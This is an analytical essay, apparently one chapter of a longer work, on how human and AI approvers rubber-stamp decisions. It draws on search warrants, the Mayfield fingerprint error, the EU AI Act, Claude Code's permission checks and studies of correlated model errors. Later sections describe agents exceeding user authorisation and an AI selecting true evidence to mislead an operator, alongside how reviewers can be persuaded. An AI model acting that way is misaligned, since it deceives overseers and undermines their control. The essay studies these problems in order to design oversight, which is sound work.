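The review times are harder to explain. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) reported that one judge took 26 seconds over a nine-page statement before allowing a search of a massage parlour. At 300 words a page, the judge would have had to read more than 6,000 words a minute to finish it, roughly 25 times the normal rate. Court officials told the newspaper that a judge might already have read an uncorrected version of the same application, or another application that repeated the same facts. De Figueiredo and colleagues allowed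 for resubmissions, repeated text and simple cases such as drunk driving, and still concluded that judges had skimmed or only partly read at least half of the warrants they approved. In a statement to KSL NewsRadio, the Utah judiciary complained of inaccuracies.

A quick decision can still be correct, since an experienced judge may know which paragraph matters. But some judges were 15 or 20 percentage points more likely to approve a warrant than colleagues in the same district, and some took seven times as long. Unless they received very different applications, they cannot all have applied the same standard. De Figueiredo and colleagues also read a random sample of approved warrants and found that some were unconstitutionally vague, some relied on uncorroborated evidence, and some contained important errors that the judge had missed. This is the most direct evidence that the review sometimes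 failed, though the sample was small.

The electronic system probably did not cause the haste. In a study published in 1985, researchers watched 84 warrant proceedings, which took a median of two minutes and 12 seconds.

Judges also have little reason to refuse a warrant, since a refusal keeps the police waiting and a mistaken approval seldom has consequences for the judge. Courts can even admit evidence from an invalid warrant if the officers relied on it in good faith. A mistaken approval mainly harms the people whose homes the police search. In March 2020, officers in Louisville, Kentucky, broke down Breonna Taylor's door and shot her dead. The judge had reportedly signed five warrants in 12 minutes, including the one for Taylor's home. Investigators later found that officers had lied to obtain that warrant, which a judge reading only their statement could easily have missed. But a careful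 reader could have noticed that the statement also contained little or no evidence to justify entering without knocking.

### Three examiners and one wrong fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. A computer search of the prints of about 47 million people returned 20 candidates. An FBI examiner decided that the fourth, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield, had left the print. A second examiner and the head of the unit both confirmed the match, knowing what the first examiner had concluded.

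The Spanish police made their own comparison and told the FBI on 13 April that the prints did not match. The FBI sent an examiner to Madrid to argue its case, and an FBI agent assured the judge who authorised Mayfield's arrest that the Spanish were satisfied with the identification. Agents arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May an independent expert appointed by the court at the defence's request also said that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, Spanish police reported that it belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI withdrew its identification five days later.

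*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) is the Justice Department inspector general's report on the error. The two men's prints were unusually similar, which is a risk of searching such a large database. If only one finger in 50 million resembled the Madrid print that closely, a database of 47 million people with ten fingers each would still contain about nine lookalikes, and the search is designed to find them. Police who use face recognition to search millions of photographs run the same risk.

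Once the examiners had found genuine similarities, they began to reason backwards from Mayfield's print. They saw features in the blurred Madrid print that were present only in Mayfield's, and they explained away the differences. They did not know at first that Mayfield was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody case. The inspector general thought that learning this probably made them less willing to reconsider when the Spanish objected.

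Examiners seem to do much better when they work blind. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger and had used database searches to find deceptively similar pairs that did not. No examiner saw anyone else's answers. The examiners declared a false match in six of 4,083 usable comparisons between different fingers, or about 0.15%. None of the other examiners who looked at those six pairs made the same mistake.

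If errors at that rate were independent, three examiners would all make the same false match about three times in a billion. The Madrid print was probably much harder than the study's average pair, so the true odds were less extreme, and some examiners might have made the false match even if blinded. The participants also knew they were being tested. Still, the study suggests that a second examiner who did not know the first one's answer would have had a good chance of stopping the error. The FBI later introduced blind verification for some cases.

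### How to recognise a formality

These inquiries suggest that rubber-stamping can happen without a heavy caseload, although people often blame it on one. The judges in Utah and the medical referee at Dukinfield had many cases, but the second doctors in Hyde did not. One of them, Vikram Tanna, signed nine of Shipman's forms in six years. The FBI's examiners were working on one of the most important cases in the world. Reducing the workload may help busy approvers, but it would have made little difference in Hyde or at the FBI.

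Lack of information is a more common weakness. The second doctors had only Shipman's story, the judges had only the officer's statement, and the doctors who pre-signed abortion forms had nothing. The FBI's examiners, by contrast, could study both prints for as long as they liked, but they failed because they knew what a respected colleague had concluded. Giving approvers the evidence is therefore not enough if they first see someone else's conclusion.

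In all four cases, approving was easier than refusing and the approver rarely learned of a mistake. Where errors are also rare, people have almost no chance to discover that their checking is poor. If one death certificate in 10,000 concealed a murder, a doctor who countersigned ten a year for 20 years would have a 98% chance of never encountering a murder. After 200 signatures without one, a careless doctor and a careful doctor would have the same record and would probably feel equally confident. Even a scandal may not change how people check. The Shipman Inquiry noted with regret that the Hyde doctors were still completing Form C in the old way after Shipman's conviction.

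An organisation can judge whether agreement is justified by comparing it with how often independent checkers disagree. In the fingerprint study, examiners who worked blind wrongly ruled out the true source in 7.5% of usable comparisons between matching prints, so even honest, skilled people sometimes reject a correct match. If a laboratory's second examiners confirmed 1,000 correct matches in a row, they would almost certainly not be working independently, even though prints already matched by one examiner tend to be clearer than average. The organisation can also mix a random sample of approved cases with some refused ones and give them to reviewers who do not know which are which and have time to read everything. It can then count how many of the approved cases the reviewers would have refused. The small sample that de Figueiredo and colleagues read was a simpler version of this test because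 it contained only warrants that judges had approved.

Requiring approvers to refuse more cases would not solve the problem. An approver who must reject one case in ten can do so without reading any of them. The approval rate would look better at 90%, but the approver would be just as likely to sign a bad case as a good one.

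## What rules require of people who approve AI conclusions, and how well people do it

Lawmakers, governments and AI companies have begun to write rules about who must agree before anyone acts on an AI system's conclusion. The Singapore Consensus, a statement by more than 100 contributors (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), lists human oversight among ten principles for managing AI agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions. Most of the rules state clearly who must approve a conclusion but only vaguely what that person must examine.

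### Two people for each biometric match

The closest legal equivalent of a two-person rule is in the European Union's AI Act. That rule applies to remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing a face on camera with a database of photographs. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the rule, forbids organisations from acting on a match unless two or more people, each with suitable skills, training and authority, have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

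Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt from the requirement only where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exemption could remove the second person where a mistake would do the most harm.

The rule does not apply yet. The European Union postponed its start from August 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The amended law covers systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

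The word "separately" rules out one person signing for both, but it does not require a blinded check. The two people confirm a match the software has already made, so both may start from its answer. They may also be close colleagues. Under the law's explanatory recital, as reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, one of them may be the person operating the system, and automatic logs of their verifications could be enough. Article 12, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the logs to identify who verified each match.

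An organisation could therefore prove that two people clicked "confirm" without proving that either looked at the photographs. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests for such duties, from simple checklists, which a log of two clicks would satisfy, to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works.

An experiment would be worth the expense, because comparing unfamiliar faces is harder than most people expect. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White and colleagues (2014) asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else, and they did no better than students. Two officers would both accept a wrong photograph about 2% of the time if their errors were independent, and about 8% of the time if their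 errors had a correlation of 0.5. Both figures may be too low for a match from a large database, because the software searches for the face that looks most similar. The FBI's computer found Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint in the same way.

### Pledges about nuclear weapons

Governments have made broader promises about nuclear weapons. The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a President's decision to use them. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next month, Congress wrote into law a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out the President's decisions.

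These promises cover different parts of the process. A pledge about the decision alone would let an AI assess the warning, draft the options and recommend one, as long as a person chose. If the President had believed the simulated attack of November 1979 and ordered retaliation, he would still have kept such a pledge. The 2022 American wording is stronger because it also covers the information the President relies on. But having a person involved at that stage helps only if they can check the AI's assessment against the sensors, as NORAD's officers checked the warning in 1979.

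All of these are policy statements that a later government can change, and none gives other countries a way to verify compliance.

### An AI that must ask before it acts

AI companies can also train a model to consult people before it takes a drastic step. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, which describes what Claude should do if it comes to believe during a task that something is badly wrong. Anthropic wants it to raise concerns, ask for further authorisation or decline to continue. It does not want Claude to take drastic action alone, and for now that includes reporting human misconduct to outsiders without permission.

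Anthropic's reasons mostly concern the model's situation rather than its intelligence. Claude often has limited access to the wider context, which may include an innocent explanation for something suspicious or the fact that others are already dealing with it. It can't always verify a claim, take time to reflect or consult a trusted colleague. Someone may be deceiving it to provoke a harmful intervention. A series of steps that each look reasonable may also lead it to a conclusion that would be dangerous to act on.

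Scale makes such errors more serious. Suppose a model wrongly concludes in one task in a million that it must do something drastic. If it handles ten million tasks a day and acts on its own conclusions, it will intervene wrongly ten times a day. A person with the same error rate who did 20 tasks every working day for 40 years would probably never do so.

Anthropic acknowledges that a Claude that never acts against its overseers will hold back even when acting would have been right. Anthropic hopes that the resulting harm is small, concedes that it may not be, and accepts it because people cannot yet verify whether a model's values and judgement are good enough to trust. In the power network example, the AI should warn the operators and leave the switches alone, even though the intruder will spread if the AI is right and they ignore the warning.

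The policy protects against a false conclusion only if the person the AI asks would recognise it as false.

### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic has also measured how well people do this. Its agent Claude Code writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve many of these commands first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect.

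Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. Anthropic's automated check, a separate AI model that reviews commands before they run, blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts also make it possible to work out how far the two overlapped:

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
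| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Two reviewers as good as the average tester, with fully independent errors, would together catch 1 − 0.864², or about 25%, of such commands. If their misses were as correlated as those of the nurses in the 2026 simulation trial, they would catch about 20%. Because each reviewer would miss most of the commands, it would take about 15 independent reviewers to match the automated check.

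The testers also stopped only 5.2% of the commands that the automated check allowed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. Some of the commands may have looked harmless to both people and software. Adding the average tester to the automated check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Tiredness and habit are the obvious explanations for the fall. But unless the researchers chose at random when the dangerous command appeared, part of the fall may be because people who click through requests quickly reach their fiftieth sooner.

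Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in an announcement that the automated check would become the default for many customers. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than a company's engineers, although knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The result is weak evidence about how an experienced engineer would treat a command that could destroy a live database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to such systems. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company reported that the check had missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. It called the switch to the check arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

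The company's evidence from real use points in the same direction as the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is harder to interpret than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

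### What a 97% approval rate means

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click without reading. As with the Utah search warrants, the approval rate alone can't show that, since most requests may deserve approval, and the planted command is better evidence.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Plans arrive less often than commands, and users can compare a plan with what they wanted, whereas to judge a command they have to predict what it will do. The same users evidently can disagree with the AI when they understand the question and care about the answer. But many of them presumably rejected a plan because they preferred a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they detect danger.

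An agent may also not follow the plan that a person approved. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off the program's permission requests or told it to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the requests turned off.

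*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files, gathered from forums, blogs and bug trackers. Human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31 the user received a request with too little information for a sensible decision. For example, a person may be asked to approve a short, ordinary command that runs a set-up script containing harmful instructions. Reading the request carefully would not reveal them. People rarely post about agents when nothing goes wrong, so these counts cannot show how often review fails, but they do show that inattention is only part of the problem.

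### More code for each reviewer

Software teams usually have a later check, in which a colleague reviews each proposed change before it enters the shared code. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted the automated check propose about 25% more changes. If their colleagues spend the same total time on reviews, they have 20% less time for each change. Reducing the number of requests one person must approve may therefore shift work to the colleagues who review the changes.

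The reviewer also starts with less knowledge. A programmer who writes a function by hand learns why it is written that way and can explain it to a colleague. Mitchell and colleagues describe developers who supervise agents as increasingly distant from the code they must review, which makes even simple faults hard to find. In that case neither the maker nor the checker has worked through the problem, so the four-eyes principle loses the first human check and part of the second.

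### Arrests that began with a face match

Police departments in the United States often treat a face-recognition match as a lead that an officer must confirm. In several cases the confirmation failed and police arrested innocent people.

In 2018 a camera recorded a thief taking watches from a shop in Detroit. Face-recognition software matched a still from the video to an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. The report stated that the match was not grounds for an arrest. A detective then put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who had seen the theft only on video. She chose Williams. Police arrested him in front of his family in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours, as Hill (2020) reported in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*.

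On paper, software, a detective and a witness had all pointed to Williams. In fact all three relied on the same poor video.

A real eyewitness is a better check, but the software weakens it too. Suppose a witness picks the suspect out of a line-up 60% of the time if he is guilty, and 10% of the time if he is innocent and police suspected him for a reason unrelated to his appearance. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by 6. But suppose police suspect him only because a computer searched millions of photographs for someone who resembles the thief. An equally honest and observant witness might pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, so being picked would multiply the odds by only 1.2.

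Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023 for a robbery and carjacking, after a face match and a victim's choice from a photo line-up. She was eight months pregnant, and the woman in the video was not visibly pregnant, a difference that a better check might have used. In *Arrested by AI*, MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer (2025) examined eight known wrongful arrests in the United States and concluded that police could probably have ruled out most of the suspects before arrest by taking basic steps such as checking alibis. An alibi does not depend on facial resemblance, so checking it can expose an error that a second look at the photographs would repeat.

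Detroit changed its rules in June 2024 as part of a settlement with Williams. Its police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face match, or on a match followed by a line-up. They need independent evidence linking the person to the crime before they can hold the line-up. This is stricter than requiring two people to confirm the match, because a second officer's agreement about the face does not count as independent evidence.

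### Fifty insurance denials at a time

In 2023 Rucker, Miller and Armstrong of the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, signed denials in batches (*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*). Software checked each claim against a list of tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for the patient's diagnosis, and sent claims that did not match to a company doctor for denial. A former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to submit a batch of 50 denials.

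Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the time alone establishes rubber-stamping here, though it did not for every three-minute warrant in Utah.

Cigna replied that the software was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that no patient went without care because of it, since it applied only to inexpensive tests after treatment. That makes the potential harm smaller, although patients could still receive a bill. But the reply does not explain what the doctors contributed by signing, when they were in no position to notice errors in the software's list.

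Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and a federal judge later allowed part of the case to proceed. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a licensed doctor or other competent health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. That requirement would have changed little at Cigna, where doctors were already signing the denials. The more useful part of the law requires the professional to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances. An inspector could test compliance by asking whether the doctor opened the patient's file.

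### When the AI writes the case for its own conclusion

Approvers usually learn about a case from somebody who wants them to approve it, and an AI can be unusually persuasive in that role. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debating champions did. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

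Both tasks differ from approving a shutdown, because an operator has technical knowledge and may have instruments to consult, while a potential donor mostly has the conversation. But the finding counts against assuming that people will notice when an AI's case is weak because it will sound weak. In an earlier experiment with almost 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, 2025).

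An AI's case can mislead an approver even if every statement in it is true, because the AI chooses which facts to include. Suppose the power network has 20 sensors, each of which shows a suspicious reading with probability 0.6 during an intrusion and 0.2 otherwise, independently of the others. An operator who picks three sensors at random and finds all three suspicious has strong evidence of an intrusion, since those readings multiply the odds by (0.6/0.2)³ = 27.

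Suppose the AI selects three suspicious readings from the 20 and shows them to the operator. It can almost always find three during an intrusion, but it can also find three about 79% of the time when there is no intrusion. The same three genuine readings therefore multiply the odds of an intrusion by only 1/0.79, or about 1.26. An operator who does not know how the AI chose them may feel as confident as the one who picked at random.

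A report the AI writes to support its conclusion does not corroborate that conclusion. Whether or not the conclusion is true, a corrupted AI that asserts it can also write a report supporting it. The report therefore does not raise the limit, worked out earlier, on what the assertion can prove. Neither does a longer report, or a second one that answers the operator's objections.

Anthropic applies this reasoning to the model that reviews Claude Code's commands. The reviewer sees what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do, but not the agent's explanations, because the company feared that the agent could talk the reviewer into a bad decision. In Anthropic's test, a version that also saw the agent's messages and tool outputs was worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's instructions. This shows that more information can make a reviewer worse, but it does not measure how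 an AI's explanations affect people, because the reviewer was software and the test changed both kinds of text at once.

Hiding the explanation can deprive the operator of useful information, since an honest AI may have noticed the one reading that matters. The operator can keep most of that benefit by treating the report as a list of places to look. If the AI reports that a substation has stopped responding, the operator can telephone the engineer there and get evidence that the AI neither selected nor wrote. The AI still chose which substation to mention, so the operator should also call a few that it did not mention.

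### Fewer requests

The most popular remedy is to ask people less often. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The agent can work without interruption, and the user decides once at the end, using a list of the changed files. The system still prompts the user before the agent opens something sensitive, such as a password file, because reading a secret cannot be undone. On 112 routine tasks, users intervened less often and the agents succeeded as often as before.

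Zhong and colleagues also gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agents noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the changes stayed in the temporary area, where the user could catch and reject them, but the test did not establish that a user would.

Reducing the number of requests would probably not be enough on its own. In Anthropic's figures, testers stopped only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before fatigue can have had much effect. The larger gain in the file system probably comes from the other change, which lets the user see what has happened to the files instead of predicting it from a command.

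Cutting power to a city does not allow this kind of trial run, because restoring the power does not undo the hours a hospital spent without it. When nobody can stage an action before it takes effect, the approver needs a forecast of its effects from a source other than the AI that proposed it.

Sending people fewer approval requests also means that something else must decide which cases they see, and increasingly that is another AI. Bengio and colleagues warn that as developers use AI to oversee AI, people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight.

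### Planted errors

Planting errors, as a bank could with false payments, can keep approvers alert as well as measure how often they catch errors. In airport security, software already inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage and then tells screeners whether they noticed the weapons. This feedback helps because, when errors are rare, approvers otherwise almost never learn that they missed one.

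Five planted errors are enough to identify a very poor reviewer. A reviewer who catches 90% of dangerous commands will catch at least four of the five about 92% of the time, while one who catches 13.6%, the testers' average, will do so less than 1% of the time. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, five natural errors would take about 5,000 requests to appear, and the organisation might never discover which ones they were.

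Testing reviewers with planted commands suits frequent approvals better than rare ones. If the AI asks to cut off a city only once in several years, the operators will see far more drills than real requests and may assume that a real one is a drill. Hawaii's false alert began with the opposite mistake, when a worker took a drill for a real attack. Reviewers who expect planted commands may also refuse more legitimate requests, so the organisation has to count those refusals as well as the errors caught. Planted commands, like planted payments, test only for dangers that somebody thought of.

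### Separated roles

Mitchell and colleagues point out that a user who supervises an agent is both trying to finish a task and judging whether each step is safe. These jobs conflict because refusing a step delays the user's own work. An organisation could assign the safety judgements to somebody who gains nothing from finishing the task, much as English hospitals now have a medical examiner review deaths instead of a colleague chosen by the certifying doctor.

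The separate reviewer will know less about what the user wanted. An instruction to delete old files may be right or disastrous, depending on a conversation the reviewer never heard. One solution is for the user to list beforehand what the agent may change, and for the reviewer to compare the actual effects with that list. For the power network, one operator could read the AI's report while another examined the sensors without it, and each could record a finding before they spoke, which would make the second operator's check nearly independent.

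Separating roles protects against persuasion and self-interest, which reducing requests and planting errors do not do directly. It is the most expensive of the three measures because it requires another trained person with time to check. It is therefore reasonable for a decision to cut off a city, but poorly suited to hundreds of routine commands a day.

All three remedies assume that the reviewer can do the AI's job well enough to spot its mistakes, but this skill can fade. Mitchell and colleagues cite what Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983, that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the moment when it fails. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found signs of such a loss of skill among doctors in Poland. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth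 in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so different patients or heavier workloads may explain some of the fall.

In a position paper that does not test its proposals, Mitchell and colleagues recommend training, job rotation, and deliberate pauses that make people think before they approve. Regular work without the AI is the most direct way to keep reviewers' skills from fading, and it would also give an organisation a record of how well they judge cases unaided.

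## Whether a second AI system can serve as the independent check

A second AI system does not get tired or lose skill through lack of practice, and the automated check in Anthropic's experiment stopped 89% of the planted commands. But when one AI checks another's conclusion, both may make the same mistake. Engineers encountered this problem with ordinary computer programs in the 1980s.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

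In multiversion programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and compares the answers. The Airbus A310 used two versions to control its wing slats and flaps. Swedish State Railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the versions disagreed. The method relies on the programs failing independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether failures are independent. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million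 random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which they had good reason to trust.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, when about two would have been expected.

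People can produce this pattern without any contact, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the others. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million. But both fail on 1% of the hard inputs (0.1 × 0.1), or one input in 10,000 overall, which is a hundred times as often, although neither programmer influenced the other. In general, the chance of a joint failure is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the failure rate across inputs.

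The students' errors fit this explanation. The program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked for only one of these angles. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the task had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. Knight and Leveson also suggested that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. Two AI systems that have passed the same tests could likewise share the mistakes that remain.

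Supporters of multiversion programming criticized the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responded that the researchers had never claimed the method was useless, only that it could be less reliable than the theory predicted. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* pointed out that testing cannot settle the matter when a system has to be extremely reliable. If two programs fail together on average once in a billion hours, testers would need to run them for about 114,000 years to expect one joint failure.

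In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They used 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. At least two of these failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected. Many made the same mistake of drawing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

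Majority voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group only 419. But voting seems to have removed almost every error except one that many programs shared. If 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, a random group of three has a 31% chance of including at least two of them, enough to outvote a correct program. The average group would then fail 131 times, which matches the figure Ron and colleagues found.

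### How often models make the same mistake

Models also share mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' multiple-choice answers on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

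These figures measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong. A second AI confirms a false conclusion only if it fails on the same question and reaches the same wrong answer.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the overlap in errors for much newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, which of two responses to a request was better. Because there were only two options, any two models that were both wrong gave the same answer. Each model was wrong about 8% of the time, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the same formula as for human checkers, when one model is wrong, the chance that another is also wrong is 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92, or about 60%, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

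Hossain and colleagues also tested weaker models whose weights are public. These were right only 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of the leading models. The table shows what each kind of checker would add to a model that is wrong 8% of the time:

| Second model | Errors it catches | Correct answers it disputes | Its agreement multiplies the odds that the first is right by |
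|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, with independent errors | 92% | 8% | 11.5 |
| Equally accurate, correlation 0.56 | 40% | 4% | 1.6 |
| 66% accurate, correlation 0.07 | 55% | 33% | 1.5 |

Agreement between two leading models is therefore weak evidence. If the probability of an intruder in the power network is 1% after the first AI's alarm, a second leading model's agreement would raise it only to about 1.6%.

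Disagreement is much more informative than agreement. When two equally accurate models disagree about which of two responses is better, the chance that the first is wrong rises from 8% to 50%. A second AI is therefore better suited to stopping an act than to justifying one. The weaker model catches more errors, but it disagrees so often that its disagreement raises the chance of an error only from 8% to 13%. Stopping is also easier on a railway, where trains can usually wait safely at a red light, than in a power network, where waiting may let an intruder spread.

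The correlation of 0.56 may be too high because some reference answers may be wrong or debatable. If 2% were wrong and all three models gave the better answer, those cases would count as shared errors. That alone would produce a correlation of about 0.23 between models that scored 92% and were otherwise independent. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the reference answers barely affected their estimate, but they report this for the weaker models, whose many real errors would hide the effect.

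Other measurements point to substantial overlap in models' errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human judges 91% of the time. If equally accurate models with independent errors had all agreed, they would have matched the majority almost every time. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a departure from the majority was not always a mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98% of the questions, but counting votes could not show which one.

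*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more favourable, and treats agreement across models as a useful guide to which answers to trust. But it also accepts that some errors will remain that no measure of agreement can detect, because every model gives the same wrong answer.

### What makes two models alike

Buying the second model from another company may do little to prevent shared errors. In Kim and colleagues' data, models from the same company gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often on one leaderboard and 7 points more often on the other. A shared architecture, or basic design, added about 8 points where they could measure it. Across the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language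 Models* (2026) found no clear difference between members of one family and other models, even among small models estimating unfamiliar quantities.

The accuracy of two models often matters more than whether they share a developer. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after controlling for developer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure, which corrects for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy and uses the probabilities they assign to each answer. One benign explanation is that strong models get the easy questions right and fail mainly on those with a plausible wrong answer.

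Results may be different for code. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems and found that the stronger models' failures were more distinctive. But voting among five programs achieved only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 24% if all five came from the same model. The studies may differ because a program can fail in many ways, while a multiple-choice question may have only one tempting wrong answer.

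None of these studies isolates the effect of training data, because companies seldom publish what they train on. Models trained on much of the same public text could learn the same falsehoods, but the measured correlations could also arise just because some questions are hard.

Models also tend to judge similar models more leniently. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' written answers without an answer key. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of those from a Llama model that had scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version. Goel and colleagues still found a preference for similar models after controlling for accuracy. Shared errors alone could explain this preference, since a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging will mark the wrong answer correct.

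All of this concerns errors that nobody caused deliberately. If an attacker has corrupted one company's model, a rival's model may be a much better check than a correlation of 0.56 suggests, because the attacker would have to corrupt it separately. If the attacker has falsified sensor readings that both models use, the two models may agree every time. An organisation cannot learn from benchmark scores which kind of attack it faces.

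### Mammograms read by a radiologist and an AI

The best field evidence for AI as one of two checkers comes from breast screening, where it works beside a person. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, software in the AI group marked suspicious spots and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The radiologists could see the scores and marks as they read, so their check was primed by the AI's output.

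The AI therefore replaced the second radiologist for most women, but not the first. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports earlier results from the trial, in which reading work fell by 44%. Removing the second reader from every mammogram would have cut it by about 50%, so nearly nine in ten women must have had a single reader.

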